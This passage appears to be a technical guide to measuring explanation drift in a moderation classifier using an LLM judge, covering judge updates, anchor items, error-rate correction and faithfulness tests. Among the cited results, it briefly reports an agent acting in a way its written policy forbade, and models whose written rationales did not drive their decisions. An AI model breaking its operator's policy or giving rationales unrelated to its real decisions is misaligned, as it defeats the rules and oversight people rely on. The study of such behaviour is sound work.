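A judge might also change without announcement. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports an apparently dramatic case. An AI agent chose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared the results, and the agent gradually used the winning approaches more. Liu measured how strongly practice on one kind of task affected the approaches the agent preferred on another. A value of 0 meant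 no effect, and anything above 0.5 counted as strong.

In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other. In June, the same procedure with the same dated version of GPT-4o gave exactly 0 in both directions in all eight runs. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is an unannounced update to the model.

But sixteen results of exactly zero suggest that the preferences never changed, as would happen if the program received no usable verdicts. The agent picked its approaches at random, so two training runs should end with at least slightly different preferences, however the judge rates the answers. Liu's test with a judge that answered at random produced clearly uneven preferences. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu found exactly even preferences and an accuracy of exactly 0, and excluded the results as a data error.

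The requests also went through an intermediary called api2d, not directly to OpenAI, and api2d could have failed or sent them to another model. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, the same named version again gave strong effects, averaging 0.99 and 1.17. A silent update could therefore explain the difference only if it was undone within weeks or affected only one route. The paper describes this repeat as a completed replication on the official service, but states in its limitations section that nobody attempted one.

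A fault in the intermediary or in the program that read the answers therefore seems more likely than a new model. The published figures are not enough to determine the cause, but GPT-4o's complete replies from June probably would be. Whatever the cause, a team that relies on a judge faces much the same danger. If its program counts an empty reply as SAME, a broken connection will make the classifier's explanations appear to have stopped drifting.

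### Editing the judge's prompt

Teams can change a judge's scores by tidying up its prompt. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yuchen Zhu had ChatGPT score eight stored outputs from Gemini with three versions of the judge's prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. With the first version, the judge failed all eight outputs for breaking the required format, and with the later versions it failed none. Eight outputs is a very small sample, but the judge scored the same eight each time, so differences between outputs cannot explain the change in scores.

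Some edits have a smaller effect. The five strict prompts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared produced fairly similar verdicts. But small changes can matter in ways that are hard to predict. In an early test by Zhu and Zhang, the judge answered A or B, and swapping which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse its ranking of the solutions, with a median correlation of −0.63.

The workshop paper recommends using fixed versions of both the prompt and the judge, and never combining scores from different versions. A moderation team that lacks the resources to recheck its judge after a prompt change should wait to correct a sentence in the prompt until it next has to replace the model.

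### Anchor items

When the drift rate rises from one update to the next, the cause may be the classifier or the judge. Anchor items help to tell which. These are fixed pairs of explanations with settled human labels, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains that changes to the classifier cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge's verdicts on them shift by more than its usual variation between runs, the judge has changed, or something around it has, such as the prompt or the program that reads its replies.

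Suppose the judge found a changed reason in 8% of the pairs after the spring update and 14% after the autumn update. In between, the provider replaced the model. The team has 200 anchor pairs, and people agreed that the reason had changed in 100 of them:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Changed anchors marked as changed | 80 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Unchanged anchors marked as changed | 5 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
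| Drift rate for the classifier's update | 8% | 14% |

Suppose the true rate was 4% both times. The old judge would report 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 5% = 8%, and the new judge 0.04 × 86% + 0.96 × 11% = 14%. Switching judges could therefore explain the whole increase, nearly all of it through extra false alarms.

One hundred unchanged anchors are barely enough to detect a shift in the judge's verdicts. If seven verdicts moved from SAME to a change and one moved the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With 200 unchanged anchors and a split of fourteen to two, the figure would be 0.4%. The team can take the anchors from the labelled pairs it used to validate the judge.

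Li's experiments confirm that detecting small shifts takes many anchors. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 new items, the method detected the replacement in 7% of simulated runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new items, it detected the replacement in every run on one dataset and in 83% of runs on another.

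Testing the results more often also increases the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one. Li describes a common practice of running a statistical test after every new observation and raising an alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level. On one dataset, this gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money. Each time an anchor is rescored, the gambler bets part of the money that the judge's distance from the human labels has changed from its original value. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100, however many anchors are rescored. On the dataset with five kinds of score, Li ran ten such series at once, one for each direction of change in each kind of score. Raising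 an alarm when any series reached 100 units therefore kept the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 10%. In the experiments, false alarms occurred in about 3% of the runs.

A team that checks its judge only when it updates the classifier can use a simpler method, a stricter significance level for each check. With ten checks a year at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers that to about 5%.

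Anchors can mislead if they differ from ordinary pairs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, switching to Gemma 4 seemed to have nearly three times as large an effect on the anchors as on ordinary proposals, while switching to GPT-5.5 seemed to have a smaller effect on the anchors. The anchor set should therefore include a good share of real pairs from earlier updates, alongside planted changes. Li also warns that the human standard may shift. If the team later decides that a narrower reason no longer counts as a change, the judge will seem to have become wrong about those anchors even though only the definition has changed, and people will have to relabel them.

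### Records that allow rescoring

Anchors show that the judge has changed, but they don't make last year's drift rate comparable with this year's. The most direct way to do that is to give the old pairs to the new judge, which is possible only if the team kept them. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, adds a short record to a history file after every run. The record contains the time, the judge's identity, the mean and median score, the share of pairs that triggered an alert and the number of pairs. This is enough to notice a sudden jump, but the summary figures alone do not allow a new judge to score the same pairs. A drift check needs fuller records:

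| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every comment, with both versions' labels, probabilities and complete explanations | A new judge can score the old pairs even after the old classifier has gone. |
| The order of A and B, and a separate list of null pairs | Both judges see each pair in the same form, and the noise floor can be measured again. |
| The exact prompt, the definition of a changed reason and the rules for unclear verdicts | An edit cannot pass unnoticed. |
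| The model name in the request and in each reply, the fingerprint, the settings and the time | The team can find the moment at which something changed. |
| The judge's complete replies, and whether the program could read them | Technical failures don't pass for verdicts. |
| The anchors, their human labels and every verdict on them | Old and new judges have a common reference. |

The complete replies are easy to leave out. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the program counted any first answer it could not read as a vote for A and did not record how often this happened, so the researchers cannot say how much of the gain came from the debate.

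An undated model name may start pointing to a new model without notice. A dated name usually fixes the model, but the provider can still change the software and machines that run it. Zhu and Zhang also found settings that didn't work as documented, including a reply-length limit that one model exceeded 39 times over. A few test requests will show whether each setting has any effect.

When a provider announces that it will withdraw the judge, the team should run the old and new judges on the same pairs while both are available. The team can then have the new judge score all the stored pairs from earlier updates together with the latest ones, in random order and without dates. If the judge is an open model, the team can avoid the deadline by keeping its own copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

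## Turning the judge's verdicts into a drift rate with a margin of error

A judge reads 500 pairs of explanations from two versions of a classifier and marks 150 of them, or 30%, as changed. The true share may be quite different, because the 150 include false alarms and leave out changes the judge missed. A team that knows roughly how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true share with a margin of error.

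The counts in this example are invented. The error rates come from the 200 rationale pairs that people checked in *DART*, where the judge had a sensitivity of 0.804 and a specificity of 0.847. That judge was used to detect harm, not changed reasons, so the results are only illustrative.

### From flagged pairs to changed pairs

With these error rates, the judge would flag 15.3% of the pairs if no reason had changed and 80.4% if every reason had. The flagged rate rises linearly with the true rate between those two values. A flagged rate of 30% is 14.7 points above the lower value, and the two values are 65.1 points apart, so the true rate is 14.7/65.1, or about 23%.

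To derive the general formula, let θ be the true rate, p the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged pairs are the changed pairs that the judge caught plus the unchanged pairs that it flagged by mistake:

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The estimated drift rate is (0.30 + 0.847 − 1) / (0.804 + 0.847 − 1) = 0.147 / 0.651 = 0.226, or about 113 of the 500 reasons. The judge flagged 91 of these, missed 22, and wrongly flagged 59 of the 387 unchanged pairs, for a total of 150 flags.

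Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges and shows that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For this judge the threshold is 44%, so if reasons change in only a minority of comments, the uncorrected rate will usually overstate the drift.

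The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags changed and unchanged pairs equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the moderation team applied these borrowed error rates to its own flagged rate of 8%, it would get a drift rate of −11%. This would mean the judge flagged fewer pairs than false alarms alone should produce, so the borrowed specificity is probably wrong for the team's pairs. Reporting the result as zero drift would hide the problem.

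### The margin of error

Treating the 150 flags as an ordinary poll result gives a 95% interval of 26% to 34%, which does not even contain the corrected estimate. The interval has to allow for the uncertainty in the error rates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of judged pairs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unchanged and changed pairs that people labelled. The three terms in the numerator are:

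| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Which 500 pairs the judge read | 0.00042 | 33% |
| Specificity, measured on 98 unchanged pairs | 0.00079 | 61% |
| Sensitivity, measured on 102 changed pairs | 0.00008 | 6% |

They add up to 0.00129. Dividing by 0.651² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.055, so the 95% interval is 22.6% plus or minus 10.8 points, or about 12% to 33%. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Here, that gives an interval of 11% to 33%.

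Specificity affects the estimate more than sensitivity does because most of the pairs are unchanged. The 98 unchanged pairs are compatible with a specificity from about 0.78 to 0.92, which would give a true rate from 14% to 30%. Sensitivity has a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.88, which moves the estimate only from 25% to 20%.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

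An interval of this kind doesn't account for using the wrong error rates. With the rough figures given earlier for the full *DART* test set, a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.93, the same 150 flags would mean a true rate of 43%, far outside the interval of 12% to 33%. A team therefore has to correct for any oversampling of flagged pairs before using the formula.

### Subtracting the noise floor

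Some of the 23% would have appeared after any retraining. If the same judge flags 21% of the null pairs, the corrected floor is (0.21 − 0.153) / 0.651, or about 9%. The update's excess over the floor is then about 14 points. The team can also get there in one step, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows for comparisons between two models:

(p_real + Sp − 1)/J − (p_null + Sp − 1)/J = (p_real − p_null)/J = 0.09 / 0.651 = 0.14

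The false-alarm rate cancels out of the numerator because it adds the same amount to both estimates. It remains only in J, so uncertainty about specificity affects the result much less. The estimate is also more precise when the real and null pairs come from the same comments. If the judge flags 60 comments in both comparisons, 90 only in the real one and 45 only in the null one, the 95% interval for the excess is about 7 to 21 points. Uncertainty from the validation labels contributes only about a tenth of the variance behind that interval.

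The cancellation fails if the judge raises false alarms more often on real pairs than on null pairs, for example because the new version writes longer explanations. If the longer explanations raise the false-alarm rate on real pairs from 15% to 20%, the corrected rate for the update falls from 23% to 16%, and the excess from 14 points to 7.

The interval of 7 to 21 points also treats the classifiers as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the new version's random seed. Suppose the team has five retrained copies, and the judge flags 17%, 19%, 21%, 23% and 25% of the pairs when it compares them with the old version. Given that spread, the flagged rate for another ordinary copy would fall within about 9.6 points of the average 95% of the time. The update's rate is 9 points above the average, so the team can't rule out the random seed as the cause, however many comments the judge reads.

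### When the judge errs differently on the new version

Any correction has to assume that something is the same in the validation pairs and the pairs being judged. Lee and colleagues compared the assumptions behind five estimators. In a simulation, they kept the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation data. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased. It therefore suits a team whose validation set is half planted changes and half unchanged pairs, since that split is unrelated to the share of changes in a real update.

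But the correction still assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that evaluations commonly use one judge and one prompt throughout, but they acknowledge that differences in length or style could break it.

The formula could also give the wrong drift rate if the mix of changes shifts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted four kinds of error in answers and had seven judges pick the better answer of each pair. On items that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% when the flaw was an omitted qualification. The drift judge in an earlier example found 80% of the planted changes but only half of the narrowings. After an update that mainly narrowed the classifier's reasons, the judge's sensitivity would be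 closer to 60%, and the formula would underestimate the drift.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ between versions of the system it judges. Three judges decided whether code patches from 35 versions of a programming agent fixed the problem, with software tests providing the reference answers. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. Li then corrected each new version's score with the error rates measured on its predecessor. This correction raised the average error in the comparison between the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse.

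Those judges were weak, with a typical J between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied any mismatch by about three to five. With a J of 0.65, it would multiply the mismatch by only 1.5. The judges' weakness explains only part of the result. In simulations of judges whose errors did not depend on the version, the correction increased the average error by a factor of 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

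Another of Li's tests shows how such a mismatch can arise. GPT-6 Sol preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 18 points on a set of customer-service tasks, although Claude's success rate was 9 points higher. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the measure of success did not penalize. Similarly, if a new classifier hedges its explanations, or names two reasons where the old one named one, a strict judge could mark more explanations as changed even if the main reasons change no more often. Rescoring anchor items would not reveal this, because the anchors contain none of the new version's explanations.

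The remedy is to label some pairs from every update. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a small audit of this kind before reusing an old calibration. In the paper's experiment, the calibration passed the audit for three altered versions of a chatbot and failed for one designed to be unhelpful. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment does not show how well the audit works with human labels.

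A small audit detects only large shifts. With 50 unchanged pairs, the margin on a false-alarm rate of 15% is about 10 points. Fiedler also warns against treating a non-significant difference as grounds for sharing error rates. On one set of mathematics questions, two models had nearly equal accuracy and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, yet correcting both with the same error rates put one model clearly behind, by 9 points. The audit for a drift check should also include null pairs, because the subtraction depends on the judge having equal error rates on both kinds of pair.

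### Using the labels directly

If people are going to label pairs from the update anyway, the team may not need the correction formula. In the validation recipe given earlier, the readers' labels implied about 37 changes among the 450 pairs, or a true rate of 8.2% with a margin of about 3 points. This estimate requires no assumption about how the judge behaves elsewhere.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study a related method for a simple random sample, called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the share of changed pairs in the labelled sample and uses the judge to adjust for an unusual sample. For example, people might find changes in 24% of 200 labelled pairs. If the judge flags 33% of those pairs but only 28% of the other 300, the labelled sample probably contains too many changes. The estimate is

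0.24 + λ(0.28 − 0.33)

where λ reflects how informative the judge is. With the error rates used here, the best value is about 0.33, which gives 22%. With a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely on the human labels alone.

For a true rate of 23%, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| The judge reads 500 pairs, and the team corrects the result with 200 labels from elsewhere | ±10.8 points |
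| People label a random 200 of the 500 pairs, without a judge | ±5.8 points |
| People label those 200 pairs, and the team combines the labels with the judge's verdicts on all 500 | ±5.1 points |

The judge adds little once the human labels exist. Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking of the methods with real votes on chatbot answers. When 10% of the items had human votes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as the prediction-powered ones and too wide to be useful. Lee and colleagues, who favour the Rogan–Gladen correction, also found that human labels alone would have given more precise estimates than any of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons. By their criterion, when the true rate is 7%, a judge with 80% sensitivity needs about 97% specificity to beat the same number of human labels.

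Validating the judge once and reusing its error rates would cut a team's labelling from 2,000 pairs a year to 200, assuming ten updates a year and 200 pairs per validation. This saving is the case for using a judge, but reusing the error rates failed in Li's experiment. Auditing each update with a few dozen labels is a reasonable compromise.

### Several pairs from one comment

The margins so far are for one pair per comment. Five retrained copies of the old version give five null pairs per comment, or 2,500 in all. If a comment has two equally good reasons for its label, the explanation may switch between them in several copies at once, so the five verdicts are not independent. The formula for panels of judges that share mistakes applies here too. With a correlation of 0.5 between pairs from the same comment, the 2,500 pairs give as much information as 2,500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 833,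 independent pairs. The margin on a flagged rate of 21% is then 2.8 points rather than 1.6.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with the same problem for a judge that decides whether two review comments are similar. Its 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers. To calculate an interval, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the pairs from each drawn paper together, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. A drift team can do the same with comments in place of papers. It should keep each comment's real and null pairs together to preserve the pairing.

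### Graded scores

When a judge grades differences from 1 (same reason) to 5 (opposite reason), reporting the average grade can hide the changes that matter. The average is 2 if every pair gets a 2, but it is also 2 if three quarters of the pairs get a 1 and the rest get a 5, which means a quarter of the reasons have been reversed.

Judges may also avoid the ends of a scale. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this habit, grading 1,000 papers from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The judge reported 312 "weak accepts" when there were 250, and 157 "accepts" when there were 200. They corrected these estimates to 265 and 195 using a table of how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. But with five grades, the team has to estimate 20 error rates instead of the two needed for yes-or-no verdicts, and some grades may be rare. It is usually simpler to choose a cut-off in advance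 and report the share of pairs above it, with the correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

### More labels or more judged pairs

Where extra effort helps most depends on the figure the team wants to report. For the corrected rate of 23%, with validation labels split about equally between changed and unchanged pairs, the margins are:

| Judged pairs | Labelled pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | ±10.8 points |
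| 5,000 | 200 | ±9.1 points |
| 500 | 400 | ±8.8 points |
| 5,000 | 400 | ±6.6 points |

With 200 human labels, the margin can't fall below 8.9 points, even if the judge reads an unlimited number of pairs. Doubling the labels brings it slightly below 8.9. Landesberg and Narayan give a square-root rule for dividing a budget between human labels and the judge's verdicts. If a label costs 100 times as much as a verdict, a rule of this kind gives about 9 labels for every 100 judged pairs in this example, so labels take about 90% of the budget.

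The same number of labels gives a smaller margin of error if more of them go to unchanged pairs. A rule from Lee and colleagues suggests labelling about two unchanged pairs for each changed one here, which would reduce the margin from 10.8 to 10.1 points with 500 judged pairs and 200 labels. The team can arrange this ratio with planted changes, but it learns which real pairs have changed only after people have read them. It also has to choose between labelling more pairs and having more people read each pair. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions, labelling new items can be better than relabelling the same ones when the budget is large.

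For the excess over the noise floor, however, reading 5,000 comments instead of 500 would narrow the margin of error from about 7 points to 3 without any new labels, if the judge's error rates are the same for real and null pairs. After that, the money is better spent on more retrained copies, which show how much the floor varies, and on labels that test whether the error rates are the same.

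## What a change in explanation does and does not show about the classifier

Suppose the judge is right that an explanation's meaning has changed, and people who read both versions agree. The old moderation classifier's explanation of "Go back where you came from, idiots" cited an insult, and the new version's cites hostility towards outsiders. The team still has to find out why the stated reason changed, because some possible causes have nothing to do with the classifier.

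| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier relies on different evidence. | Without "go back where you came from", the new version no longer calls the comment toxic. | Delete each cited phrase and run both versions again. |
| The explanation method behaves differently. | Someone updated the highlighting software between the two runs. | Explain both versions with the same software and settings. |
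| The inputs changed. | Autumn's comments mention people's origins more often than spring's did. | Run both versions on both sets of comments. |
| A written justification changed without any link to the decision. | The language model that writes the justifications has started to mention hostility more often. | Change the feature that the justification cites and see whether the label changes. |

A change in explanation can have several causes at once. Reruns can rule out the software and the comments, but it takes more work to tell whether the classifier relies on different evidence or is only being described differently.

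### Deleting the cited words

The team can delete each cited phrase in turn and compare how both versions respond. These probabilities that the comment is toxic are invented:

| Text | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Full comment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without "idiots" | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Without "go back where you came from" | 0.90 | 0.35 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the old version's label depends on "idiots" and the new version's label depends on the other phrase, so the classifier has changed. If both versions had responded the same way to each deletion, the explanation method would more likely have caused the change in explanation. The test adds little if the highlights came from a deletion method, because it mostly repeats that method's calculation.

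There is also the reverse test, which keeps only the cited words. If s is the classifier's score for its original label, x the full text and R the cited words, the two measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This can happen when evidence is redundant. Suppose either phrase in the comment is enough for the classifier to treat it as toxic. Deleting "idiots" lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the word looks irrelevant, but "idiots" alone still scores 0.90, so it also looks like a complete explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in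 itself, so the choice depends on the claim being tested. Deletion tests the claim that the comment would have been acceptable without the word, and retention tests the claim that the word was enough by itself.

The retention test is easy to pass. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation that highlights the whole input always passes. For some classes, almost any highlight does. For example, a single point is enough to "explain" why a network contains no loops, because removing parts of a network can't create a loop. Similarly, deleting words from an acceptable comment such as "Thanks for a helpful article" will hardly ever make it toxic. The test is therefore informative mainly for toxic comments.

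Both tests need a comparison with randomly chosen words. The highlights in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) passed the deletion test, because deleting the top-ranked parts of 728 utterances reduced the probability of the predicted class much more than random deletions did (an area under the curve of 0.137 against 0.024). But they failed the retention test, because keeping only the top-ranked parts moved the predicted strength of feeling further from the original than keeping random parts did.

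*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes methods that deal with the unnatural text deletions produce by retraining the model on the altered inputs or filling the gaps with plausible content. The simplest way to fill a gap in a comment is to substitute another word, such as "everyone" for "idiots". If the classifier is a language model, the team should also repeat the test with small, irrelevant edits, because *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that removing a comma can be enough to change the output.

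### Testing a written justification

If a classifier justifies its decision in writing, a team can edit the feature it cites to test whether the decision depends on that feature. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers changed single facts in scenarios where a language model could choose to halt a deployment. When they raised a stated probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The other facts may have justified keeping the decision, but a new fact in a rationale is still weak evidence that the decision depends on it.

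Justifications can also contain information about how a model behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had language models predict another model's behaviour, with and without that model's explanations of itself. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

A moderation team can use this to test for drift. If the reason has really changed from insult to hostility towards outsiders, the new version should be less likely to flag "you idiots" and more likely to flag "Go back where you came from". The team writes down two sets of predictions for a few dozen new comments, one based on the old justifications and one on the new, and then runs the new version on those comments. If the new justifications predict its labels no better than the old ones do, probably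 only the description changed, as may have happened with the programming rationales that changed while the code still passed its tests.

When a system writes its justification before its label, researchers can also replace the justification and see whether the label changes. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) did this on a fact-checking task with LLaDA, a language model that can fill in text in any order. The researchers first forced the model to give wrong verdicts and had it write supporting justifications. When they then supplied those justifications and let the model choose the verdict, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, which shows that the justifications could influence the verdict. But without this intervention, LLaDA settled on a verdict within the first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards. The fact that a justification can change a verdict does not necessarily mean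 that it produced the original one.

### When explanations changed before performance fell

A real change in what a classifier relies on can give early warning of failure. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) studied classifiers of graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. They kept each classifier fixed while the graphs changed over 130 steps. Most graphs in the positive class contained two patterns, A and B, and either was enough to identify a graph as positive. In the simulated drift, A faded before B.

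While pattern B remains, a classifier that can use both A and B keeps giving the right label. But its importance scores move from A to B as A fades, so the explanation changes before the label does. The same could happen in moderation if users learn to avoid insults. A classifier that also recognises hostility towards outsiders would still catch many of their comments until they learned to disguise the hostility too. In the meantime, its explanations would show that it had lost one of its two sources of evidence.

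A classifier without a second source has no such period. To find out which models had one, Szandala and Raczkowski deleted A from graphs collected before the drift and measured the accuracy that remained. Of 30 models that differed only through ordinary variation in training, 18 stayed above a preset threshold of 0.96. The researchers then thinned out the edges of A gradually. They counted performance as failing when the classifier's sets of possible labels, designed to include the right label 90% of the time, no longer did so. For the 18 models, the explanations triggered an alarm a median of 20.5 steps before performance failed. For the other 12, the alarm came a median of 3.5 steps after the failure.

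The alarm can miss failures even in models with a fallback. When both patterns disappeared at once, there was no time for a warning. When the background of the graphs became denser, performance collapsed in all 30 runs, but the main explanation monitor did not raise an alarm because the models still relied on the same patterns. On a real network of Bitcoin transactions, the monitor detected artificial drift a median of 27 steps early, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. However, it gave no warning of the one real event in the data, the sudden shutdown of a darknet market.

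A simple measure of how many edges each point had gave a longer median lead over all the harmful runs than the main explanation monitor did, 8 steps compared with 3, when the researchers set both to raise no false alarms on harmless changes. The edge measure also detected the denser background. The explanation monitor's advantage is that its alarm points to a change in what the model relies on, whereas the edge measure can't distinguish that from a change in the graphs alone.

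Szandala and Raczkowski also tried a score based on deleting edges, but it gave no early warning (its median lead was −7 steps). Such a score changes only when the predictions do, so it can't detect a shift between two patterns that are each sufficient for the same prediction. The deletion test for comments has the same weakness. If removing "idiots" has no effect, the team should also remove both phrases together before concluding that the word doesn't matter. Hemmat and Fatemi include a similar check that replaces the most important features as a group.

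### Different standards behind similar accuracy

Explanations can also help diagnose uneven treatment that isn't visible in an accuracy figure. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. They used 421 sentence templates and changed only the group named in them, which was women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, above 0.95.

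Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about the other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed no clear gap. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but caught the same statement about another group.

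The rationales in these pairs accompany different labels, and a model that has answered "not hateful" has to give some reason for that answer. The rationales only suggest a cause for the gap that the missed statements already prove. Wang and Song therefore treat the rationales as the models' stated criteria and do not assume that they record how the models reached their labels.

A further experiment shows that some stated criteria affect the labels more than others. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6, and either change could be due to chance. DeepSeek had earlier passed one statement because, it explained, the statement did not target a protected characteristic, but specifying that sex is protected was evidently not enough to close the gap.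 The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and the reason it gave was that immigrants were not on the list. Here, editing the cited criterion changed the labels, which is much better evidence that the classifier used that criterion.

The study compares groups within one model, but a moderation team can use its method to compare versions by adding identity-swapped comments to the probe set. If the old version's explanations mention hostility towards a group for every variant, and the new version's mention personal dislike only when the target is women, the team has found a change that an overall drift rate would hide.

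### When drift was a poor guide to performance

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, hoped that drift in importance scores would predict which sentiment classifiers do badly on new kinds of text. They trained classifiers on film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews or tweets and tested each on the other three, which gave 12 combinations. Their attribution drift score is

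ADS(S, T) = 1 − cos(a_S, a_T)

where a_S and a_T are the average importance scores on the original and the new kind of text. They correlated it with the difference in F1 score between the two. The correlation was 0.21 when they used a separate classifier for each kind of text, 0.007 when one classifier explained both, and 0.04 when they also left out words that did not occur in both.

Twelve combinations are too few to rule out a useful relationship, because a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.7. The reasons for the failure are more convincing than the correlations. With one classifier, the drift score was between 0.72 and 0.96 for every combination, so it barely distinguished easy combinations from hard ones. Most of the shared words were general, such as "great" and "terrible", and their importance hardly changes. Leaving out the other words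 removed the slang and hashtags that Harkare and colleagues think caused the classifiers to fail. A team that compares explanations of film reviews with explanations of tweets should expect a high drift rate whether or not accuracy suffers.

In medicine, explanations are supposed to help doctors notice individual mistakes. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each positive finding, they measured how strongly the attribution map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image.

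The maps changed between hospitals, but in no consistent direction. For the convolutional network DenseNet-121, they became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The overall median hardly changed, because each hospital had a different mix of findings. For the vision transformer, the maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, while in Hanoi they changed in one direction for four findings and in the other for two. An overall drift rate for moderation could also stay flat while the reasons for particular labels changed.

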